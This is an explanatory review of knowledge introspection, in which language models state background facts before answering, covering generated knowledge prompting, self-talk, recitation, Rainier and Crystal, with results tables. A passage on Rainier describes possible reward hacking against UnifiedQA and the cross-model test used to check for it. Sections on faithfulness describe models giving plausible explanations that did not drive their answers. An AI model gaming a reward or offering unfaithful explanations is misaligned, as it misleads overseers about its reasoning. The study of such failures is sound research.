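# Stating background knowledge before answering: effects on the accuracy and transparency of language models

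## What does it mean for a model to state its knowledge before answering?

In knowledge introspection, a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word) writes down a relevant fact before answering a question. *CRYSTAL* (Liu, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an item from a school science test: "What comes from cows?" The eight options include pork, rice, corn and the correct answer, "nutritious fluid". A model trained to answer directly picked pork. The researchers' own system, Crystal, first wrote "Cows produce milk" and then, with that sentence added to the question, picked "nutritious fluid".

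Crystal generated the sentence "Cows produce milk" from its parametric knowledge rather than looking it up. Parametric knowledge is whatever training has stored in a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The sentence is a knowledge statement, a short sentence of background fact that is relevant to the question but doesn't settle it, since a reader still has to notice that milk is a nutritious fluid. "Nutritious fluid comes from cows" would have been answer leakage, because it gives away the answer without offering a reason for it.

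Here q is the question with its options, k is a knowledge statement, and a is an answer. In the introspection step, a model samples a statement from p(k | q), the probability it assigns to each possible statement given the question. In the answering step, a model picks the option with the highest p(a | q, k), its probability given the question and the statement. Direct answering, the baseline for every comparison, uses only p(a | q).

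A statement rectifies an answer if the model is wrong on p(a | q) and right on p(a | q, k). It misleads if the model is right without the statement and wrong with it. The change in accuracy is the share of questions rectified minus the share misled, so a small gain can result from many changed answers. If statements rectify eight answers in a hundred and mislead the model on six, accuracy rises by two points although fourteen answers changed between right and wrong. Strictly, both answers must come from the same model. Liu and colleagues do this in their definition by giving Crystal an empty statement. The cow example is looser because the answer "pork" came from a separately trained model.

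One model can do both steps, as Crystal does, or two can share them. In *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) had OpenAI's GPT-3 write the statements, then gave them to other models to answer, including T5, a smaller Google model. "Stating its knowledge" doesn't quite fit this setup, because T5 receives the statement from another model, and any gain may simply reflect GPT-3's greater knowledge. If a single model does both steps, the fact was already in its weights, so it is much less obvious why stating it would help.

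The Crystal paper claims that stating knowledge before answering gives a model more correct answers and makes the basis for them visible. It puts the second claim strongly, saying that the introspected knowledge "reveals the reasoning paths that lead to the final predictions". A person can see the stated knowledge, but showing that it led to the prediction requires separate evidence.

### What "transparent" can mean

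A statement is readable if a person can understand it without knowing how the model works. Nearly all knowledge statements are readable, unlike a printout of a model's internal numbers. A statement is plausible if a reader finds it a convincing reason for the answer. "Cows have four legs" is readable and true, but it isn't a convincing reason for choosing "nutritious fluid". A statement is faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers kept confusing these qualities, especially plausibility and faithfulness.

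A model can state true and relevant knowledge that has no effect on its answer. Suppose a model has learned from its training data to choose the longest option. It is asked "Where does milk keep best?" and given the options "a drawer", "a shelf" and "a refrigerator in the kitchen". The model writes "Cold slows the growth of bacteria in milk", which is true and is the reason a person would give, but it picks the refrigerator because that option has the most words. The answer stays the same if we delete the sentence or replace it with "Milk keeps best in a drawer", but it changes if we lengthen "a shelf" to "a shelf in the cupboard under the stairs". Someone who sees only the question, the sentence and the answer cannot tell that the sentence had no effect. Showing this requires an intervention, a deliberate change to the stated knowledge with everything else held fixed.

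A model may reach the right answer without using the knowledge it stated. Its accuracy does not suffer, but the statement is still a wrong explanation of how the model reached the answer.

In one real case, Crystal was asked what an anemometer measures. It correctly wrote, "An anemometer measures wind speed and direction", but then chose air pressure. The model trained to answer directly got this question right. Crystal's statement and answer conflict, so any reader can tell that the answer did not follow from the statement. In the milk example the two agree, so the reader has no such warning.

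Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness. If people could see how a model reached its answer, they would not need the explanation, so their ratings measure plausibility. As an example of the danger, they describe a judge who consults a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend and assumes that the accompanying explanation is the model's actual reasoning. In that case, a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome.

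An explanation can also be useful without showing how a system decides. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, because the sensible-looking ones go with correct answers, but they would learn nothing about how the system decides. In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) also treats plausibility, usefulness and faithfulness as separate qualities that need separate tests, and warns that unfaithful explanations can give people unjustified confidence in a model's output.

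Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the process it describes, so a determined critic will always find some input on which the two differ. They would rather know how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs. The same approach seems right for knowledge statements, where the question is how often and how strongly the answer depends on the statement.

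### Retrieval, chain of thought and self-report

Retrieval systems get their facts from outside the model, from an encyclopedia, a database or a web search. In their 2021 experiments, Liu and colleagues used retrieved text as a comparison, including Wikipedia sentences for one test and Google snippets for another. A retrieved sentence can contain something the model never learned, and readers can consult its source. Introspection gives readers no source except the model, but a model can write something about any question, while databases of everyday knowledge have large gaps.

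The knowledge a model states may not be true. *Unsupervised Commonsense Question Answering with Self-Talk* (Shwartz, West and colleagues, 2020) describes the weaknesses of language models as a source of facts. People rarely write down the obvious, so training text contains less of it than one might expect. Models also give high probability to false sentences that resemble true ones, such as "birds cannot fly", and BERT, a 2018 Google model, sometimes gave red as the colour of a dove.

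Chain of thought is the broader practice of having a model write free-form reasoning before its answer. This reasoning can include facts, calculations, restatements of the question and rejected options. A knowledge statement is narrower because it gives a premise without the inference. The Crystal paper defends this narrower form by arguing that arithmetic and logic have explicit steps to write down, whereas everyday questions depend on facts that people seldom put into words. Liu and colleagues found an OpenAI model's chain of thought on the cow question uninformative. Their criticism was partly of the example prompts used at the time, and it doesn't necessarily apply to current models, which often write long chains of thought that include knowledge statements. Much of the newer evidence about whether stated reasons are faithful comes from these longer texts.

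The word "introspection" is likely to cause confusion, because most recent papers with the word in their titles are about whether a model can report on its own internal states. An example of such a report would be "I was thinking of milk when I chose." Binder and colleagues, in *Looking Inward* (2024), look for knowledge a model has about itself that its training data neither contain nor imply. In knowledge introspection, the model draws only on what its training data contain, and it makes statements about the world that anyone can check, such as "Cows produce milk."

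Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for a self-report to count as introspective:

- The report is accurate.
- It depends causally on the state it describes.
- That dependence runs inside the model, and not through text the model has already written.
- The report rests on an internal representation of the state, so that the state is not simply spilling over into words.

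The third condition shows the contrast clearly. In knowledge introspection, the statement is supposed to influence the answer through written text.

Researchers disagree about whether models can introspect in Lindsey's sense. Lindsey planted concepts in the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude models. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named them about 20% of the time under the best settings, and Lindsey calls this ability highly unreliable. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also supports the view that changes inside a model affect its reports. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found that models predict their own behaviour better than other models can.

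By contrast, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, studied 21 open models and found no such advantage when models judged their own grasp of grammar. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) showed that when a prompt nudged four open models toward a concept, the models often mistook it for direct tampering with their activity. They judge the evidence for self-monitoring insufficient. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook-style overview, reasonably calls the results mixed.

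Researchers can study knowledge introspection without settling this dispute. Even if no model can report anything reliable about itself, they can test whether an answer depends on "Cows produce milk" by changing that sentence and checking whether the answer changes.

### Where the idea came from

In *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) paid crowdworkers to explain the correct answers to everyday questions. They then trained a language model to write similar explanations and gave these to BERT, which answered the questions. Accuracy on their development questions rose from 63.8% to 72.6%. They called the process "reasoning" when the model wrote its explanation from only the question and the options, and "rationalization" when it wrote the explanation after seeing the answer. An explanation can influence the answer only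 if it comes first, and even then it may not.

Answer leakage was present from the beginning, since 58% of the crowdworkers' explanations contained the correct answer. But Rajani and colleagues report that training on only the explanations that shared no words with any answer option still beat the baseline, so leakage does not explain all of the improvement.

In *Explaining Question Answering Models through Text Generation*, Latcinnik and Berant (2020) wanted the model to generate a few words between question and answer that a person could inspect. They said explicitly that they were not trying to raise accuracy. They recognized that the part of the system that answers could ignore those words, or that the generating and answering parts could come to give them meanings a person wouldn't recognize. Much of their design is meant to prevent these problems.

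Shwartz and colleagues' self-talk method appeared in the same month and needed no extra training. The model generates a question, such as "What is the purpose of the internship?", and then an answer, which it uses as background for the original question. This raised accuracy substantially on four of six tests. But crowdworkers judged many of the statements that had corrected an answer to be unhelpful or even false. A statement can evidently help a model in ways that readers would not recognise.

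Liu, Hallinan and colleagues (2022) introduced the term "knowledge introspection" in *RAINIER* to describe a model putting into words the premises behind an answer. Their system used one model to write the knowledge and another to answer, and Crystal combined the two roles in a single model a year later. Both papers cite the same book on human reasoning, by Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber. The Rainier paper cites it for the claim that people can generally introspect the reasons for their conclusions, while the Crystal paper cites it for the claim that the knowledge behind everyday judgements is often obscure even to the people who make them. The later reading fits better with the psychology research that Singh and colleagues review, which finds that people often invent explanations of their own behaviour. Other researchers use different terms for similar methods. Huang, Zhong and colleagues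 (2025), in *Empowering Self-Learning of LLMs*, call a closely related process "inner knowledge explicitation".

### The tests

Most of the early experiments used multiple-choice tests of everyday or school knowledge, which make it easy to count how many answers a statement corrects or makes wrong. The best known is *CommonsenseQA*. To create its questions, Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) started with a concept from ConceptNet, a database of everyday relations, and several other concepts that all had the same relation to it. Crowdworkers then wrote questions that each singled out one of these related concepts, so that loose word association would not be enough to answer them. The final dataset had 12,247 questions. For Winogrande, according to *Beyond Language* (2020), a model scores the same sentence twice, once with each option in the blank.

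| Test | What the model does | Options | Score by guessing | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Answers a question about everyday life | 5 | 20% | Where does Paul get carrots without driving anywhere? (refrigerator) |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | Judges whether a statement is true | 2 | 50% | Golfers try to get a higher point total than others. (no) |
| QASC | Answers a grade-school science question that combines two facts | 8 | 12.5% | What comes from cows? (nutritious fluid) |
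| OpenBookQA | Answers a science question | 4 | 25% | What are fish that live far below the surface known as? (deep sea animals) |
| PIQA | Chooses the better way to reach a practical goal | 2 | 50% | To find spices easily, arrange them alphabetically or by heat? (alphabetically) |
| Winogrande | Fills a blank with one of two candidates from the sentence | 2 | 50% | At a business meeting about the budget, "the _ was boring". (meeting) |
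| NumerSense | Fills in a missing number word | 12 (zero to ten, and "no") | about 8% | Penguins have _ wings. (two) |

The guessing column matters when comparing results across tests, because a score of 55% is barely better than guessing on Winogrande but more than four times the guessing rate on QASC.

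## How is a model prompted to state knowledge and then use it?

The simplest way to get knowledge statements from a model is to show it a few examples and let it continue the pattern. Liu and colleagues did this with GPT-3 in 2021 and called the method, which involves no training, generated knowledge prompting. For each test they prepared one prompt, which starts with an instruction such as "Generate some numerical facts about objects", gives five demonstrations, and ends with the new question and the word "Knowledge:". GPT-3 then continues the text, usually with a sentence like those in the demonstrations.

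Each demonstration pairs a question in the style of the test with a statement that helps to answer it. The researchers' guideline was that the statement should leave a step of reasoning to do. For "Penguins have _ wings" they used "Birds have two wings. Penguin is a kind of bird." They give "Penguins have two wings" as a poor demonstration because it answers the question directly. The guideline is meant to prevent answer leakage. If the demonstrations contain answers, GPT-3 will tend to write answers too, and the answering model will only have to copy them.

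The statements in the prompts don't always follow the guideline. The same NumerSense prompt pairs "there are _ feet in a yard" with "A yard is three feet." For CommonsenseQA 2.0, the statements are Google search snippets, and the one for "Greece is larger than mexico" gives both areas and concludes that Mexico is 1,389% larger. No later step filters out statements that contain the answer, so some of the gains reported below probably include leakage.

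GPT-3 wrote 20 statements for each question. It chose each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from the most likely options, which together made up half of the total probability. This lets the statements vary without becoming too strange. Liu and colleagues removed duplicates and blanks, and cut off each statement at the end of its line or after 64 tokens. For CommonsenseQA 2.0, they found that five longer statements worked better.

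### Choosing an answer from twenty statements

The answering model never sees the 20 statements together. It reads each one separately, placed in front of the question, and it also reads the question alone, which makes up to 21 prompts. For each prompt it computes a probability for every option by multiplying the probabilities of the option's tokens and then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. The method picks the option that has the highest probability under any single prompt:

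answer = the option a with the largest value of max { p(a | q), p(a | q, k₁), p(a | q, k₂), …, p(a | q, k₂₀) }

One of the paper's examples is the QASC question "Sponges eat primarily". Given only the question, the answering model gave "cartilage" a probability of 0.95 and the correct answer, "krill and plankton", a probability of 0.00. Adding the statement "Sponges eat bacteria and other tiny organisms" before the question raised the probability of "krill and plankton" to 0.99. Because this was higher than the 0.95 for "cartilage", the answer changed to the correct one.

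Because the plain question is one of the prompts, a statement can change the direct answer only if it makes the model more confident in another option than it was in its first choice. If the best statement had raised "krill and plankton" only to 0.90, the answer would have been "cartilage". The margin can be very small. When asked how many legs an easel can have besides four, the model gave "two" and "three" a confidence of 0.45 each and wrongly answered "two". The statement "A tripod is a kind of easel" raised "three" to 0.46, which changed the answer. That statement has the relation roughly backwards, but the rule compares only the model's confidence and does not check whether statements are true.

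Taking the maximum also means that each answer comes from one identifiable prompt. A reader can examine the selected statement, ignore the other 19, and compare the model's probabilities with and without it. In the sponge example, this comparison shows that the statement changed the answer, but not that the model used it as a reader would, by recognizing that krill and plankton are tiny organisms.

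Liu and colleagues also tried adding the probabilities across prompts and multiplying them. Suppose the sponge question had one more statement, an irrelevant one that left the original probabilities unchanged. Adding across the three prompts would give "cartilage" about 1.9 and "krill and plankton" 0.99, so the irrelevant statement would bring back the wrong answer. Multiplying heavily penalises any option that is very unlikely under even one prompt, and "krill and plankton" had a probability near zero under the plain question. On QASC's development questions, T5 scored 58.32% with the maximum, 56.26% with the sum and 55.94% with the product. It scored 48.16% with no statements, so the choice of rule accounts for only about two of the ten points gained.

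Accuracy on the same questions generally rose with the number of statements, levelled off at 20 and then began to fall. Liu and colleagues suggest that further statements may add more noise. This would make sense under a rule that lets a single confident prompt decide the answer.

### Does it matter what the statements say?

On test questions, generated statements raised T5's accuracy from 64.05% to 72.47% on NumerSense and from 44.89% to 55.00% on QASC. Models already trained on this kind of question answering gained less. One rose from 76.74% to 80.33% on QASC, and another from 70.2% to 73.03% on CommonsenseQA 2.0. T5 and GPT-3 are long out of date, so these scores are now only of historical interest.

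As controls, Liu and colleagues replaced the knowledge statements with other text from GPT-3 and kept the rest of the procedure the same. The table gives the percentage of development questions answered correctly. "Zero-shot" refers to T5 without training on the test in question, and "fine-tuned" to a version that was trained on it.

| Text placed before the question | CommonsenseQA, zero-shot | CommonsenseQA, fine-tuned | NumerSense, zero-shot | QASC, zero-shot |
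|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.89 | 85.18 | 67.5 | 48.16 |
| Random sentences | 21.79 | 85.42 | 68.5 | 49.35 |
| Continuations of the question | 42.51 | 85.34 | 70.5 | 55.83 |
| GPT-3's own answers | 51.84 | 84.93 | 73.0 | 52.48 |
| Knowledge statements | 47.26 | 85.34 | 78.0 | 58.32 |

GPT-3 wrote the random sentences without seeing the question. They test whether any extra text would help, or whether T5 benefits merely from having 21 chances to produce a confident answer. We can rule out both explanations for zero-shot T5, since random sentences added about one point on NumerSense and QASC and nearly halved the score on CommonsenseQA, to little better than guessing. The selection rule may partly explain this drop, because if each random sentence shifts the probabilities arbitrarily, taking the maximum selects the most extreme shift.

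Continuations of the question, which GPT-3 wrote without being asked to be informative, test whether text only needs to be on topic to help. On CommonsenseQA and NumerSense, they produced about a third of the gain from knowledge statements, or somewhat less. On QASC, they produced three quarters of it, leaving only 2.5 points that could come from asking for knowledge. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of asking for knowledge, though, because a continuation can easily contain a relevant fact or even the answer.

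In another control, GPT-3 generated 20 answers instead of 20 knowledge statements, to test whether the statements helped only by indicating GPT-3's answer. The statements worked clearly better than the answers on NumerSense and QASC, which rules out that explanation for those datasets. On zero-shot CommonsenseQA, the answers worked better (51.84% against 47.26%), so the explanation remains possible there.

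GPT-3 also answered the questions by itself, after seeing a few examples. It scored 71.58% on CommonsenseQA and 66.09% on QASC, well above zero-shot T5 with GPT-3's statements, so anyone with access to GPT-3 would have done better to ask it for the answers directly. But on NumerSense, T5 with the statements scored 78.0%, while GPT-3 by itself scored 60.5%.

The fine-tuned results give no evidence that content matters. Random sentences scored 85.42% and knowledge statements 85.34%, a difference of one question out of 1,221 in the development set. Content made more difference on QASC, where a fine-tuned model improved from 81.75% to 84.02% with knowledge and only to 82.18% with random sentences. Still, a small gain over direct answering means little without a comparison to irrelevant text.

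Retrieved text gave mixed results. On NumerSense, sentences from Wikipedia and a collection of general facts raised the test score by only about one point, while generated statements raised it by more than eight. On CommonsenseQA 2.0, Google snippets did slightly better than generated statements. On QASC, T5 scored 76.89% when given the facts the question writers had used, 18 points more than with GPT-3's statements. T5 could therefore make good use of the right facts, but GPT-3 often didn't supply them.

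GPT-3's greater knowledge cannot explain every gain, since Liu and colleagues found that its score on NumerSense rose by nine points when it answered with its own statements. The size of the model that wrote the statements still mattered. When T5 answered, statements from the largest GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), added 10.5 points. Statements from a version with 6.7 billion parameters added 5.0, and those from the two smallest versions made no significant difference.

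### Templates, recited passages and borrowed examples

The self-talk method of Shwartz and colleagues, published a year earlier, prompts the model with fixed sentence openings instead of the demonstrations used in generated knowledge prompting. For each test, the researchers wrote a list of question openings and a matching answer opening for each. "What is the definition of" goes with "The definition of _ is", and, for a test about time, "How long did this take?" goes with "This lasted for". The model completes each question opening in five ways and then writes ten short answers to each question. The method picks the option that is most probable when paired with any single answer, which is nearly the same rule as the maximum above.

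Templates need no example statements, but they limit what a model can say, and someone has to write new ones for each kind of test. Shwartz and colleagues chose theirs partly based on what the models did well, and the models were better at definitions than at causes or times. With various sizes of GPT-2, self-talk raised test accuracy from 63.4% to 69.5% on PIQA and from 50.6% to 58.0% on a test about the timing of events, but lowered it from 34.0% to 26.9% on CommonsenseQA. The templates may not have caused the drop, because when Liu and colleagues used them with GPT-3 writing the statements and T5 answering the questions, accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 39.89% to 45.37%, about two points less than with their own demonstrations.

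In *Recitation-Augmented Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2022) had models recite whole passages from memory before answering open-ended factual questions. They compare this to a student in a closed-book exam who is asked for the tenth decimal of π. The student has probably never read the sentence "the tenth decimal of π is 5" but may well be able to recite the digits in order and count. Similarly, a recited passage resembles a model's training text more closely than an answer to a question does. A good recitation often contains the answer, so the model then only has to find it.

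The model recites 20 passages, answers once from each, and gives the most frequent answer. With this procedure, OpenAI's Codex improved from 31.45% to 35.84% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and Google's UL2 improved from 48.73% to 53.42% on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. But these comparisons are between a vote of 20 answers and one direct answer, and the vote seems to matter a great deal. In the paper's breakdown of the TriviaQA results, UL2 answered correctly from a single recitation only 45.7% of the time, less often than without recitation. Meta's OPT also did worse, with 42.6% from a single recitation and 45.9% from answering directly. Random sampling makes passages more varied but less accurate, so answering from the single most likely passage might have worked better than these averages suggest.

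Sun and colleagues made a fairer comparison on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document. The model recited several passages in a row so that later ones could build on earlier ones. With 20 votes for each method, Google's PaLM scored 26.46% with recitation and 23.73% with chain of thought.

*Knowledge Rumination for Pre-trained Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) changes the answering step because a model can have a fact available and still answer as if it did not. For example, one fine-tuned model said that a carnivorous bird is likely to be "prey", although the same model completed a sentence about carnivores with "predator". The paper's prompts begin with phrases such as "As far as I know". In the smaller models, these prompts do not produce a sentence. The method takes the model's internal numbers at the blank after the phrase and feeds them into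 one of its layers, so a reader cannot inspect the knowledge being used. This raised the CommonsenseQA score of RoBERTa, a 2019 model, from 68.7% to 70.3%.

Yao and colleagues used readable statements with GPT-3 and told the model to answer according to them. On OpenBookQA, GPT-3 scored 44.8% when it answered directly, 55.3% with generated knowledge prompting and 60.7% with the added instruction. The researchers conclude that placing a statement before a question isn't enough to make a model use it well. The instruction isn't enough either, since in 24% of the remaining errors on OpenBookQA, GPT-3 had recalled something helpful and still answered wrongly. On SocialIQA, a test about people's motives and reactions, ordinary chain of thought scored 51.3%, compared with 42.3% for their method.

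All of these methods use the same demonstrations or templates for every question in a test. *ZEBRA* (Molfese, Conia and colleagues, 2024) instead looks up solved examples that resemble each question. Each example consists of a question, its options and some explanations. The model imitates these explanations to write new ones for the question it has to answer, then answers with all the new explanations in a single prompt. With five examples per question, the average score of four small models on CommonsenseQA rose from 73.2% to 76.9%. In the same paper, neither self-talk nor generated knowledge prompting improved the average score of one of these models, Llama-3, over eight tests.

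The paper's main illustration is a question about where a revolving door serves as a security measure. The system finds an example about revolving doors in places where people spend the night, with the explanation "Revolving doors are commonly found in hotel lobbies and banks." The model then writes "Revolving doors are used as a security measures in banks" and answers "Bank". This is a poor statement by the penguin guideline because it gives the answer away. It is also only partly introspection, since the example's explanation already mentioned banks. For most of the tests, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash was given the correct answers when it wrote the explanations, so the model may be learning to justify an answer more than to look for one.

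Other variants mainly change the form of the text. The survey *Reasoning based on symbolic and parametric knowledge bases* (2025) describes GenRead, in which a model writes whole documents about the question, and HintQA, in which it writes several hints. In Self-Prompting, the model makes up question-and-answer pairs with passages and explanations, then uses them as demonstrations.

### Prompts for newer models

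Some recent prompts look much like those of 2021. In *Commonsense on Demand* (2025), Llama-3.1-70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b write a piece of everyday knowledge before judging how a hypothesis relates to a premise. The prompt contains three examples and a request for "concrete, factual knowledge that is widely accepted", but no instruction to leave the answer out.

Current models can also do without examples. One prompt in *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) instructs a model to "think step by step to recall the relevant factual knowledge carefully" and then give its final answer. The model writes the facts and the answer in one continuous text, and the prompt doesn't set the number of facts. This is much easier to set up than 20 statements and 21 prompts. But the knowledge is no longer in a separate sentence that a researcher can remove or replace, so controls like those of 2021 take an extra step.

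*Thinking to Recall* (2026) gives an example in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked to name the tenth king of Nepal. The model answered incorrectly with reasoning off, but with reasoning on it listed the kings and got the name right. The researchers then extracted the facts from its reasoning, removed the one that named the tenth king, and gave the rest back to the model with reasoning off. It answered correctly. When they replaced the facts with meaningless filler that took the same amount of computation, it was wrong again. For this question, at least, neither the extra computation nor a leaked answer explains the improvement.

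In *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) keep the statements separate by having the model write them as triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object. The model starts with up to ten triples that a search found in documents related to the question. These provide clues, but the researchers remove any that contain the answer. The model then adds its own triples, and a second, unchanging model answers from the combined list. When an added triple turns a wrong answer into a right one, that triple is the only change to the input. However, the researchers don't describe a filter to stop added triples from naming the answer, so a success may show only that the first model could supply the answer.

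Prompting alone helped little in this format. On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, Qwen2.5-7B scored 27.2% when it answered directly and 27.6% when it first added triples. After Ying and colleagues trained it to write triples that led the second model to correct answers, the same procedure scored 33.1%.

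## How is a model trained to state knowledge that helps?

Datasets of everyday questions include correct answers but not the statements that would best support them, so training a model to write such statements requires another way to judge them. In 2022, Liu and colleagues first trained a model called Rainier to imitate statements written by GPT-3, then rewarded it for statements that made a second model more likely to answer correctly.

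Rainier started as T5-large, which has 0.77 billion parameters. For the imitation stage, the researchers used generated knowledge prompting to get 20 statements from a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 for each question in eight datasets. Rainier then learned to produce these statements from the questions. This stage teaches a small model to write somewhat like a larger one, but it doesn't favour statements that help answer the question.

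In the second stage, Rainier reads a question with its options and writes a statement. UnifiedQA-large, a general question-answering model, answers with and without the statement, and the difference between the two answers determines Rainier's reward. This is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and becomes more likely to produce those that earn high rewards. Ordinary training, which traces an error back through smooth calculations, doesn't work here because a statement is a sequence of separate words. The researchers used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how much each update can change the model. They kept UnifiedQA's weights fixed because they wanted Rainier's statements to be useful to many answering models.

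### Rainier's reward

UnifiedQA gives each option a score S, the average log-probability of the option's tokens. The margin m is the correct option's score minus the highest score of any wrong option. It is positive when UnifiedQA answers correctly and negative when it answers wrongly. If m(k) is the margin with statement k and m(∅) the margin without a statement, the reward is

r = ½ [ tanh m(k) − tanh m(∅) ]

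The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. It rises steeply around zero and flattens on both sides, so a change near the boundary between wrong and right has more effect than an equal change elsewhere.

Suppose a statement raises the margin from −1 to +1, which corrects UnifiedQA's answer. Since tanh(1) is about 0.76 and tanh(−1) is about −0.76, the reward is ½ × (0.76 + 0.76), or about 0.76. If another statement also raises the margin by 2, but from +1 to +3, the reward is only ½ × (0.995 − 0.762), or about 0.12, because UnifiedQA already had the right answer. A statement that lowers the margin from +1 to −1 makes the answer wrong, and its reward is about −0.76.

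The minus sign in the paper's formula for S must be a mistake. In the paper, UnifiedQA's answer is the option with the highest score. With the minus sign, a one-word option with a probability of 0.9 would score 0.11 and one with a probability of 0.1 would score 2.30, so the less likely option would be chosen.

Liu and colleagues also tried simpler rewards. Rewarding the rise in the correct option's probability gave an average accuracy of 60.69% on datasets Rainier had trained on and 40.91% on others, compared with 60.36% and 41.53% for the tanh reward. Replacing tanh with a sharp step, which rewards a statement only if it changes whether the answer is right, gave 58.32% and 41.16%. The step doesn't reward a statement that only brings a wrong answer closer to being right, so Rainier has less to learn from. Still, average accuracy differed by only about two points across all the rewards they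 tried.

A reward for better answers could also favour strange strings of words that happen to push UnifiedQA towards the right option. To prevent this, the researchers subtract a penalty when Rainier drifts from the model that came out of the imitation stage:

R = r − 0.2 × log [ p(k | q) / p_imitation(k | q) ]

If Rainier has become ten times as likely to write a statement as the imitation model was, the logarithm is 2.3 and the penalty is 0.46. The researchers first rescale r so that rewards at the start of this stage have a standard deviation of 1, which makes 0.46 a substantial penalty. Gibberish is penalized especially heavily because the imitation model almost never writes it. The penalty for a fluent falsehood is much smaller, since GPT-3 wrote falsehoods too, and annotators later judged a quarter of the statements they examined to be false.

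### How much did Rainier help?

For each question, Rainier writes ten statements, and UnifiedQA chooses its answer by the same maximum rule as generated knowledge prompting. The table gives average accuracy on development questions. Rainier was trained on eight datasets, called "seen", but Liu and colleagues' average for them covers only five. The middle column adds the other three, two of which have two parts each.

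| Statements given to UnifiedQA-large | Five seen datasets | All eight seen datasets (ten parts) | Four unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.07 | 60.45 | 39.59 |
| GPT-3's (13 billion parameters) | 59.54 | 63.04 | 45.00 |
| Rainier's, after imitation only | 57.00 | not reported | 40.70 |
| Rainier's, after both stages | 60.36 | 62.58 | 41.53 |

Rainier's statements raised accuracy by 5.3 points on the five datasets, with the largest gain on QASC, from 43.09% to 54.97%. But they slightly lowered accuracy on every part of the other three, which reduces the average gain over all eight to 2.1 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that UnifiedQA had little room to improve on those three because it had already been trained on them.

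"Rainier: Reinforced Knowledge Introspector for Commonsense Question Answering" also reports that Rainier's knowledge can exceed the quality of GPT-3's, although Rainier is about 16 times smaller. This is true on the five datasets included in the paper's average, but GPT-3's statements did slightly better over all eight and clearly better on the unseen datasets. Much of the gap on unseen datasets comes from NumerSense, where GPT-3's statements raised accuracy from 26.5% to 38.0% and Rainier's only to 30.0%. Rainier seems to have learned what kind of statement helps on familiar kinds of question, but this doesn't give it the facts that a much larger model has stored.

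Rainier needed both imitation and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 3.4 points over imitation alone on the five seen datasets, but by only 0.8 on the unseen ones. Imitation was needed first because a model that starts out writing useless statements rarely receives a reward it can learn from. Without it, accuracy was lower than with no statements, at 53.68% on the seen datasets and 36.83% on the unseen ones.

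Rainier might also have raised its score through reward hacking, exploiting quirks of whatever assigns the reward without doing what the designers intended. For example, it might have found phrases that push UnifiedQA-large towards certain options without giving any relevant information. Such phrases should help other models much less, because those models have different weights and quirks. Liu and colleagues therefore gave Rainier's statements to three other sizes of UnifiedQA and to another model, Unicorn. Average accuracy rose for all of them, including one four times as large as Rainier.

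This is good evidence that Rainier did more than exploit one model, though three of the four test models are closely related to the one it trained with. The test can't detect answer leakage, since a statement that names the right option will help almost any model. Rainier's reward doesn't discourage leakage either. For example, given a riddle about who killed a man in a shop, Rainier wrote, "The doctor is the one who killed the man."

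### Crystal: one model in both roles

Rainier's training taught it to write knowledge for UnifiedQA but did not teach UnifiedQA to use that knowledge better. In 2023, Liu and colleagues tried to fix this with Crystal, a single T5 model that both writes the knowledge and uses it to answer the question. The prompt ends with "Knowledge:" or "Answer:" to indicate which step the model should perform.

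Crystal's training also has two stages. In the first, it learns to imitate statements from a version of GPT-3 and to answer questions given those statements. In the second, it writes its own statements, and the tanh formula sets the reward for each one according to its effect on Crystal's answers. The researchers call this self-feedback, but the correct answers still come from the datasets, so Crystal isn't rewarded for statements that support its wrong answers.

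Crystal alternates between the two tasks, practising writing statements for 500 training steps and then answering with its latest statements for another 500. Liu and colleagues compare this to the expectation-maximization algorithm in statistics, which alternates between estimating something unobserved (here, the knowledge behind an answer) and adjusting a model to fit the estimate. When they trained the smallest Crystal on both tasks at once in both stages, its accuracy was 66.31% instead of 66.74%, so alternation seems to help only a little.

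A shared model also saves memory. Rainier's reinforcement learning requires four models: Rainier itself, a copy of it from the imitation stage used to calculate the penalty, the frozen UnifiedQA, and a model that estimates how well an unfinished statement will do. Crystal needs only itself and a copy from the imitation stage. This made it practical to train a version with 11 billion parameters, although the training still took 64 graphics processors.

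For comparison, they trained T5 models of the same sizes on the same questions to answer directly. The scores are average accuracies on ten seen and fifteen unseen tests.

| Parameters | Seen: direct answering | Seen: Crystal, first stage only | Seen: Crystal | Unseen: direct answering | Unseen: Crystal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 770 million | 65.07 | 66.16 | 66.74 | 60.93 | 62.95 |
| 3 billion | 75.84 | 77.79 | 78.33 | 67.73 | 72.06 |
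| 11 billion | 82.49 | 84.08 | 84.58 | 76.83 | 80.37 |

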